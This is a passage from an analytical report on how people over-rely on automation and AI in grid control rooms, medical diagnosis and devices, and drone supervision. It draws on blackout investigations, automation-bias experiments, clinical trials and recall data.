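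Older records also become less useful as wind and solar power grow. Marot and colleagues, who work for the French grid operator RTE, warned that a grid's behaviour can now change within a year, so that familiar remedies stop working. Simulators can supply some of the cases missing from the records, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found the 2003 blackout so complex to simulate that we might never be able to prove fully how it unfolded.

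### AI in the control room

GridOptions, an AI tool at the Dutch and German grid operator TenneT, advises operators on congestion up to 24 hours ahead. It searches for ways to reconfigure the grid and presents several, with evidence for and against each. The operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) argues that offering several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, because operators have to compare plans instead of accepting or rejecting a single one.

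GridCompanion, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, is also an advisory tool. It uses a language model to help staff analyse faults and grid data, and can read from the control room's systems but not change anything in them. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) reports that grid operators have begun testing it in working environments. Fraunhofer offers a programme that introduces such tools in phases.

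EPRI's aLLarMa lets operators ask questions about alarms in plain English and helps them decide which alarms are most urgent. In March 2026, EPRI presented a new feature that suggests basic actions. EPRI says the tool's design eliminates hallucinations (invented answers). A tool without hallucinations could still rank a serious alarm too low, and an operator who worked only from the top of the list would miss it.

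Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, uses a controller called the Optimizer to buy control energy, the extra or reduced generation that corrects an imbalance between supply and demand. The Optimizer predicts how much the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without human approval. Operators regularly review the results, but only after the orders have taken effect.

The Optimizer at first only gave advice, and operators relied on it too little. Steiner, a communication manager at Swissgrid, writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that they were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the Optimizer into an autopilot. This ended the under-reliance because operators no longer chose whether to follow its advice,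 but it also removed the check they had made each time they decided. Steiner gives no figures on how often the Optimizer errs or how many of its errors operators catch.

### Studies of grid operators

Viebahn and colleagues tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, senior operators at TenneT. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered a questionnaire about trust in AI. Four completed every task without help, the other four needed some help, and nobody failed. The average score was 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust.

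Three of the operators then did broader tasks while the researchers recorded them. These operators rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and their workload at zero. The researchers chose two of the three because they had done very well in the first part, so these ratings may be more favourable than the whole group's would have been.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not include any case in which the AI gave poor advice. It therefore shows that operators can use the tool, but not whether they would catch its mistakes. Operators sometimes skipped the last step, viewing the exact switching actions in a plan, because they already knew the actions. This saves time when the plan is right, but a wrong switching action might be visible only in that view.

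The second study, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), was a design project by TenneT and Delft University of Technology. In two sessions at TenneT, senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers used what they learned to propose ways for operators and AI to plan together. The study did not measure how well operators detected errors.

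The claim that grid operators over-rely on AI is an inference from aviation, medicine and laboratory work. TenneT could test it by planting a bad plan among the options, but one round would prove little. If all eight operators rejected the plan, their true miss rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Several rounds over a year or two would give a better estimate and would also show whether operators check less over time.

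Unlike radiologists, grid operators can test a proposed action in a simulator based on the physics of the grid. This check is reliable only if the simulator's data is accurate. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the regional coordinator's grid model failed to reach a solution, and a shared database did not show that a line was out of service. If an AI and a simulator use the same wrong data, the simulator may confirm the AI's mistake.

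### The North American blackout of 2003

During the blackout of August 14, 2003, grid control room operators failed to act when their alarms stayed silent. This is a clear example of an omission error, although the software involved was conventional, not AI.

FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, monitored its lines with a computer system that raised an alarm when something went wrong. That afternoon the alarm software stalled while processing an event. The rest of the system kept collecting mostly correct data, so operators could have found the problems by searching through many screens. But they relied on alarms to know where to look, and the system had no alarm to warn them that the alarm software had failed.

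| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarms stop |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | A first major line fails, carrying 44% of its rated load |
| 15:32 | A second fails, at 88% |
| 15:41 | A third fails, at 93% |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:05 | The Sammis-Star line fails and the cascade begins |
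| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have shut down |

The alarm software was still stalled when it moved to the backup server, so that server failed too (a common-mode failure). Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics indicated that everything was running. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

The first three lines failed because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Under NERC's rule, the operators should have begun making the grid secure again after the first failure, but they did not know the line had failed, and the second line failed 26 minutes later.

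The August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the total U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 could have prevented the blackout. That is about 2.4% of the demand eventually affected.

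The operators had other evidence that something was wrong. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Later callers included the regional coordinator and staff at a nuclear plant. Rejecting the first call looks more like the strong form of automation bias than inattention, because the operator heard the contrary evidence and still relied on the computer.

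FirstEnergy's operators probably trusted their alarms because a broken alarm system looks the same as a quiet grid. The alarms did not have a long record of reliability. They had failed before, and one employee with experience as an operator told investigators that such failures were not unusual. The control-room log even has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, though the operator may have written it later.

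Silence from an alarm system is stronger evidence of a fault when alarms normally sound often. Suppose they arrive independently at an average of *λ* per hour. The chance that a working system stays silent for an hour is then e^(−*λ*). At ten alarms an hour, this is about 1 in 22,000, so an hour of silence strongly suggests a fault. At one alarm an hour, it is 37%, so an hour of silence is only weak evidence. An AI that filters out unimportant alarms would therefore reduce operators' workload but make its own failure harder to notice. A regular signal confirming that the filter is working would help, provided it is based on a test of whether real alarms get through and not just whether the program is running.

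Working alarms would not have guaranteed a response. The regional coordinator received alarms about FirstEnergy's equipment but missed them, partly because its operators had to look up which line each alarm referred to.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in a collapse too fast for operators to stop. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists no causes that involve AI.

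The problem was excessive voltage. Reactive power sustains the electric and magnetic fields in a grid's equipment, and machines that absorb it lower the voltage. Shortly after noon, power and voltage on the grid began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France reduced the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage in Spain.

Just after 12:32 the voltage began climbing quickly. At 12:32:57 equipment near Granada disconnected to prevent damage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. The lost generators had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the Granada disconnection, the Spanish and Portuguese grids were falling out of step with the rest of the European grid.

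Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators had to connect them manually. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators did not have time to connect the rest. They had disconnected some only minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage too low.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage on the morning of the incident. EPRI warns that so many actions can leave operators with a poor picture of the grid, because the software that assesses the grid's safety typically runs only every five or ten minutes. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. They own power plants, so they have an interest in drawing attention to how others ran the grid. But ENTSO-E's panel also found that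 manual switching was too slow. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, denies that it failed.

Operators were actively intervening during the Iberian blackout, so over-reliance on a machine does not explain it, and more automation might have helped them. Accounts differ on how firmly the panel recommended more automation. Power Magazine reports the panel as saying that grid operators should put shunt reactors under automatic control. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a milder recommendation to analyse the options and consider a common European approach.

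### Where people are too slow

Some grid decisions have to be automatic because no operator can diagnose a fault and respond within a few seconds. But automatic equipment also spread both blackouts. In 2003, protective devices responded to overloads as if they were short circuits and disconnected lines that had no fault. In 2025, in the first collapse of its kind in Europe, some generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. The Iberian grid's emergency system cut off customers as intended, but its designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation, and EPRI notes that cutting demand can sometimes make excessive voltage worse.

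A fast response does not necessarily require AI. A conventional controller could connect a shunt reactor whenever the voltage stays above a set level for a few seconds. Engineers can test this rule across the whole range of voltages, but they cannot test every combination of inputs to a neural network that takes thousands of measurements. They would still have to make sure that many controllers acting at once did not push the voltage too low.

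AI has more to offer when there are many possible actions to compare, as in congestion planning, where operators also usually have more time to check its proposals. But Koster and colleagues found that operators have time to examine a plan a day ahead, when the weather forecast is uncertain, and must act quickly close to real time, when they know what the problem is. Checking a plan a day ahead is not enough, because the conditions it assumed may have changed by the time operators use it.

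Grid companies have some official guidance on how far to rely on AI. NERC's N-1 rule, as it stood in 2003, concerned the state of the grid, so an AI's plan would have to leave the grid as secure as an operator's plan would. The cybersecurity guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC depends more on what the AI does. GridOptions only makes recommendations, which can go through existing approval procedures. Because GridCompanion and aLLarMa use language models, a person should make any safety decision based on their output. The Optimizer requires more caution because it acts directly.

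The Optimizer's failsafe could be a return to manual control. Swissgrid's current operators should be able to take over, because they activated control energy themselves for decades. Operators who join later will have had less practice. Marot and colleagues warned that relying on persuasive recommendations could erode operators' expertise, with potentially catastrophic results when the system failed. They recommended regular training and manual problem-solving. At Swissgrid, operators could balance the grid by hand for a few shifts a year, at some extra cost for control energy.

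## Medical devices and clinical decisions

A radiologist may not learn for a year or more whether an AI was right about a mammogram, while a grid operator with a simulator can find out sooner. Even so, the evidence on over-reliance is much better in medicine than in grid operation. Researchers have given doctors and nurses wrong AI advice to see whether they follow it, and have run large trials with real patients. AI appears dangerous in the experiments with wrong advice but useful in most of the trials.

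### Devices that advise and devices that act

Most medical AI only advises clinicians, so an error harms the patient only if the clinician accepts the wrong advice or misses what the AI left out.

Some devices make a diagnosis by themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes a trial of a system that checks people with diabetes for retinal damage. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the condition and cleared 90.7% of those without it. In ordinary use, with no specialist checking the result, about one in eight patients with damage would go home believing their eyes were healthy.

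Other devices act on the body. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program predicts where the level is heading, and a pump adjusts the dose, often while the user is asleep. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and the sensor reads 180 when the true level is 120. A program aiming for 120 will give 1.5 units too many, and the true level will fall towards 60, which is dangerously low for someone asleep. A limit on the dose would reduce the harm, but it has to allow enough insulin for a large meal, so it cannot rule out every harmful dose. Many of these programs are conventional control software, but an AI doing the same job would carry the same risk.

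The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, published a discussion paper in 2026 on devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby whose members include device makers, supports the idea. An insulin pump would rank high on both. A program that drafts cancer treatment plans for a doctor to approve would rank lower on independence, though that ranking is right only if the doctor reads the plans before approving them.

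### The FDA's list and recalls

*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. None of them used generative AI, so a doctor who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis is using a tool the FDA has not authorised for that purpose.

Few of the listed devices have public evidence that they improve patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) linked only 34 devices to registered trials, and three of those trials measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. The count may miss trials that independent researchers ran after a device went on sale, because the paper found registered trials through links in the FDA's own summaries. Most devices reach the US market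 through the FDA's 510(k) process, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a trial in patients.

Recalls give some idea of how often manufacturers find faults after release. In the US, a recall can mean correcting a product or withdrawing it. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices (6.3%). These devices had 182 recalls between them, 109 for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. That fits the argument that testing before release misses faults, though many AI devices were too new to have had late recalls.

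In a similar study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted 43 recalled devices out of 903. Like Lee and colleagues, they found more recalls among devices without clinical testing. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. But when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between devices, the link became too uncertain to rule out chance.

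Ren and colleagues also found reports of use-related problems for 12 of the 43 recalled devices (28%), compared with 19 of the other 860 (2%). This category covers people using a device in ways its manufacturer did not expect. It could include over-reliance, but the reports do not show how often it does.

A recall happens only after somebody notices a fault, so recall counts will be too low wherever users have stopped checking. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a model from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals used it. In a test by outside researchers, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. Although it failed often, Sánchez notes that routine use had not revealed how poorly it performed. Each nurse sees only a few cases of sepsis, and a patient the model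 missed can look like any other patient who suddenly got worse.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

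| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* quotes the researchers' conclusion that automation bias can affect all radiologists "regardless of expertise".

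The experiment probably overstates the danger to patients. A radiologist who chose the category next to the right one counted as wrong, although the patient might have received the same care. The radiologists also never read the images without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right by themselves.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without AI. They were looking for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in the brain's arteries. The AI raised a false alarm in ten of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time with it. The very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both cases. There were only three readers at each level of experience, so this is weak evidence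 that experts are immune to false alarms, particularly given the mammogram results.

Nurses can follow an AI's wrong prediction even when the evidence against it is on the same screen. Morey, Rayo and Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitor simulated patients remotely. Each participant rated ten patients from 0 to 10 by how concerned they were that the patient was heading for an emergency. They all saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's prediction, its notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

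Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100%. The researchers scored performance from participants' ratings of concern about patients, so these figures don't measure the share of patients misjudged. The AI's notes barely affected the ratings, even when they contradicted its prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might have had less influence.

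Training in the use of AI does not prevent the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. One group received its normal answers. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the answers for three of the six patients. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the first. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the errors must have lowered the scores of those who did by more than the average difference between the groups. The trial had no group without the course and no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the training helped or whether even the flawed answers were better than none.

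*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure of automation bias. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. A case counted as automation bias only if the expert's first answer was right and the AI's wrong estimate overturned it, which separates automation bias from lack of skill. Such reversals happened about 7% of the time, within the 6% to 11% range found by earlier studies in other medical fields.

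Time pressure, which applied to half of the images, did not make wrong reversals more frequent, but it moved the resulting answers further from the truth. Overall, the AI improved the experts' estimates. The experts gave its estimate nearly as much weight as their own, which is about right when two estimates are independent and equally good. In many cases this may have been a sensible use of advice, although Rosbach and colleagues call it anchoring.

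### What planted errors can measure

These experiments measure how people respond when the AI is wrong, not how often it is wrong. The AI's suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main set, half of the brain scans and, for one group of physicians, half of the fictitious patients. The experiments help to estimate *m*, the reviewer's miss rate in the earlier formula for expected harm, but not *p*, the AI's error rate.

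Real AI systems can also have high error rates. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 radiographers and students an AI that looked for fractures and other abnormalities in x-rays of arms and hands. It had performed well on its developers' test images, but because of distribution shift it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. A hospital that checks the AI against known diagnoses should discover such a high error rate within days, but hospitals do not always check, as the case of the sepsis model shows.

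Even the estimates of *m* may be wrong for a reliable AI. Because of the prevalence effect, people should catch a larger share of the errors when one suggestion in three is wrong than when one in 1,000 is. But radiologists may take more care with real patients than in an experiment, and the wrong suggestions that researchers choose may be harder or easier to spot than an AI's natural errors.

Experiments can also distort how common a disease is. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the women whose mammograms the radiologists read had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. The radiologists therefore probably missed a smaller share of cancers than they do at work.

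A study could test how radiologists handle AI errors that are realistically rare, but it would have to be large. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 mammograms, 30 radiologists who each read 1,000 would encounter about 30 errors in total. At 200 mammograms a day, each radiologist would need five days. The study would measure how often the group misses the AI's errors on average, but would show little about any one radiologist or about the effect of years without an error.

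### Trials in which AI helped

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in ordinary breast cancer screening by randomly assigning nearly 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

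Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In the final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women either way.

The best evidence on over-reliance in the trial comes from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. If the radiologists had missed many cancers because the AI gave no warning, interval cancers should have been more common among women screened with AI. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 18%.

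The trial's use of AI to sort mammograms by risk may have helped. It produced a smaller group in which cancer was much more common, so the prevalence effect should be weaker there, and two radiologists read those mammograms. But if the AI scores a cancer as low risk, only one radiologist is left to catch it. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

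*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with a fairly accurate but sometimes wrong AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. Of the 5,264 pairs of answers, 477 (9.1%) went from wrong to right with AI and 32 (0.6%) went from right to wrong.

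The AI's answer was wrong in 120 of the readings (2.3%). In 93 of those 120 (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the 77.5% overstates automation bias. The AI mostly failed on cases that the pathologists also found hard, as in Strigini and colleagues' mammogram example. Without AI, the pathologists were right in at most 39 of the 120 readings. The AI's error overturned 12 of these correct answers, or at least 31%. This percentage is uncertain because the 120 readings come from only 15 cases, each seen by eight pathologists.

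Under-reliance caused more wrong answers than over-reliance in this trial. The AI alone was right in 97.7% of the readings, and the pathologists were right in 91.7% with its help. They gave roughly 350 wrong answers when the AI was right and 94 when it was wrong. Sánchez describes a similar result from an earlier trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

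Pathologists should not defer to the AI on everything. In a separate study of 1,357 consecutive patients at the same hospital, Guo and colleagues found that the AI did worse at predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none.

Guo and colleagues also used those patients to estimate how often a hospital could skip the second pathologist if it did so whenever the AI was confident that a biopsy showed cancer. This would have applied to 172 of 250 biopsies, and the AI was right about all 172. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with an error rate as high as 1.7%. The true rate could be even higher, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same patients they tested it on.

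### How both sets of results can be true

The experiments and the trials are compatible because an AI can help in most cases and mislead people badly in the few it gets wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases,

accuracy with AI = (1 − *e*) × (accuracy when the AI is right) + *e* × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time without AI. With AI, the doctor is right 85% of the time when the AI is right and 25% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the doctor's overall accuracy rises to 83.8%. If it is wrong in 30% of cases, as in the main set of mammograms, accuracy falls to 67%, even though the doctor responds to errors in the same way. In this example, AI improves the doctor's accuracy as long as it is wrong in fewer than one case in six.

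The trials are therefore the better guide for an ordinary decision about whether to use a device, because they measure the total effect on realistic cases, including any automation bias. A hospital that rejected the Swedish system because of the mammogram experiment would miss cancers it could have found.

The trials are a much weaker guide to rare failures. About 340 women in the AI group had cancer detected at screening. If the AI always missed a type of tumour that makes up 1% of cancers, the trial would have contained only three or four examples, too few to notice a difference. Its results also provide no evidence about a later faulty update, which could affect every clinic at once. The experiments are more informative about such failures, because they suggest that clinicians would catch fewer of them than the good average results imply.

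### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

A doctor who uses AI for long enough may become worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. The clinics had introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Whether doctors used it depended on the date of the examination.

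Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a statistically significant drop (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

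Critics have noted that other things also changed. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had not lost any skill. The study also did not compare these clinics with ones that never adopted AI, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Sánchez considers the result a signal that needs further testing.

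Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the earlier period. Yet randomised trials show that this kind of AI increases detection. In one trial with 685 patients, the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it. In another with 1,058 patients, it was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it. Something other than dependence on the AI may therefore have reduced detection across the clinics. But a loss of skill could also have reduced detection in examinations with AI, since the software can mark only what the doctor brings into the camera's view.

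Even if the whole fall was a loss of skill, AI could still benefit patients overall. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 9 percentage points when it is on, and the loss of skill lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. Patients then gain on average as long as doctors use AI for more than 40% of examinations. The loss would matter most during an outage like the one CrowdStrike caused, when every doctor has to work without AI on the same day. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. Junior doctors who train with AI from the start may never fully acquire the skill, and a before-and-after study cannot detect that.

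### Reported injuries in surgical navigation

Surgical navigation systems show a surgeon where an instrument is inside the patient's body. They only give information, but the surgeon acts on it within seconds, and a wrong movement can cut an artery. In February 2026 Reuters reported on the TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use in sinus operations close to the eyes and brain. In 2021 its maker at the time, Johnson & Johnson's Acclarent unit, added AI to the system.

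According to Reuters, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the AI was added. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull.

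Two patients who had strokes after surgeons injured a major artery have sued in Texas. They allege that the system's AI contributed to their injuries and that the system was arguably safer without it. One lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any injury. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using the system in operations where something went wrong.

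The FDA's reports cannot settle the dispute because anyone can submit one, the FDA does not confirm the cause, and the reports do not show how many operations went well. The number of reports per year rose roughly eight- or ninefold after the AI was added. Wider use of the system could explain much of that rise, as could surgeons and lawyers paying more attention to a product with AI in it. Navigation systems without AI can also show the wrong position, for example if the patient's head moves after the surgeon has matched it to the scan.

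If the allegations are true, whether the surgeons over-relied on the system depends on what else they could see. A surgeon made a commission error by following the display even though the camera showed a familiar landmark elsewhere. If blood or diseased tissue hid the landmarks, the surgeon had little to check the display against, and closer attention might not have prevented the injury. Investigators would need the recorded instrument positions and the video from each operation to tell these cases apart.

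## Uncrewed aircraft

Unlike a pilot on board, a remote operator cannot feel the aircraft shake, tilt or lose power, or look out of the window, and must rely only on what the aircraft transmits. If the operator's display and the autopilot take their altitude from the same faulty sensor, the operator sees the same wrong figure that the autopilot is using and cannot detect the error by watching the screen more closely.

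The radio link also adds delay. Some large military drones communicate through a satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A picture travels up to the satellite and down to the operator, and the operator's command makes the same trip back. That takes about half a second, in which an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second covers about 24 metres. Small delivery drones usually have faster links, but any link can fail, and the aircraft then has to follow instructions that engineers wrote in advance. Amazon designed its MK30 delivery drone to find a clear spot and land by itself when it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

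### One supervisor, many aircraft

Companies can save labour by having one person supervise several aircraft, but each aircraft then gets less attention. Suppose a supervisor looks at *N* drones in turn for 6 seconds each, and one of them develops a visible fault 30 seconds before it would crash. The supervisor sees the fault in time if any part of a look falls within those 30 seconds. With six drones or more, the chance of that is

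(30 + 6)/(6 × *N*) = 6/*N*

With six drones, the supervisor always sees the fault, but with ten the supervisor sees it only 60% of the time, and with 20 only 30%. These figures are optimistic because they assume the supervisor recognises the fault at a glance and never stops to deal with anything else.

A supervisor can handle more drones by waiting for them to signal that they need help. If each drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person has time for ten at most. As the software improves, the drones can fly alone for longer, and the company can assign more of them to each supervisor. But this calculation assumes the requests are spread out. If a storm arrives and all ten drones need a minute of help at once, the last one waits nine minutes. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009) presents a more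 detailed way to predict how changing the number of vehicles or the system's design affects the whole team.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a drone light show in Orlando, Florida, on December 21, 2024, where one pilot was in command of 500 drones. Shortly before the show, the crew restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that had faults. The systems on all the others showed green, but nobody had sent the drones the file with their final flight paths. The crew had also set the show's position 7° out of line, which put the boundary meant to contain the drones too close to the audience. Drones collided soon after take-off, and one hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries.

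The accident shows how hard it is to supervise so many aircraft, though it is not evidence about AI, because the drones were following a script. The pilot had to depend on summary indicators, which could be green even when the drones had the wrong instructions. After the collisions, the pilot judged it safer to let the remaining drones finish the show than to pause it. The company later proposed allowing more time for preparation and having another person confirm that the crew had completed every step.

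### Trusting silence and obeying alarms

Researchers who study alarms use "reliance" narrowly, to mean getting on with other work while the alarm is silent. They call acting promptly when it sounds "compliance". Operators may stop trusting an alarm's silence if they have known it to miss faults, and may respond slowly to a real alarm if they have heard many false ones.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, compared the effects of an automated aid's false alarms and missed failures in two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants. Each participant flew a simulated drone along a series of routes while searching for targets and watching for system failures, which the aid was meant to flag. False alarms made participants worse at handling system failures, while missed failures made them worse at their other tasks, presumably because they were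 checking the gauges themselves.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues also tracked where participants looked. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The results were consistent with the distinction between reliance and compliance.

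Adding drones can weaken a supervisor's compliance with alarms even if each drone is as reliable as before. Suppose each drone gives one false alarm every 10 hours and has one real fault every 10,000 hours. A supervisor of one drone hears a false alarm about once a shift, while a supervisor of 20 hears two an hour. In both cases, there are about 1,000 false alarms for each real fault.

The aids in these experiments made errors often enough for people to notice and adjust, so the results probably understate how much people trust the lack of an alert from an aid that rarely fails.

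Making automation less reliable would not keep supervisors alert. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had people supervise several simulated drones, and some participants had more reliable automation than others. On the more demanding surveillance task, accuracy fell over time, especially when the automation was less reliable. Participants also depended on the automation less as the session went on, but if they had been growing complacent, they should have depended on it more. Fatigue may explain the drop in accuracy better, since less reliable automation leaves people with more work.

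Operators in some military tasks have almost no time to check anything, as Patriot crews found in 2003. In 2004, Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies automation, examined decision aids for such tasks, including redirecting missiles in flight, and warned that they can lead to automation bias. Offering several options, as TenneT's grid tool does, may not help a missile crew, which may have no time to compare them.

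### The MK30 test crashes

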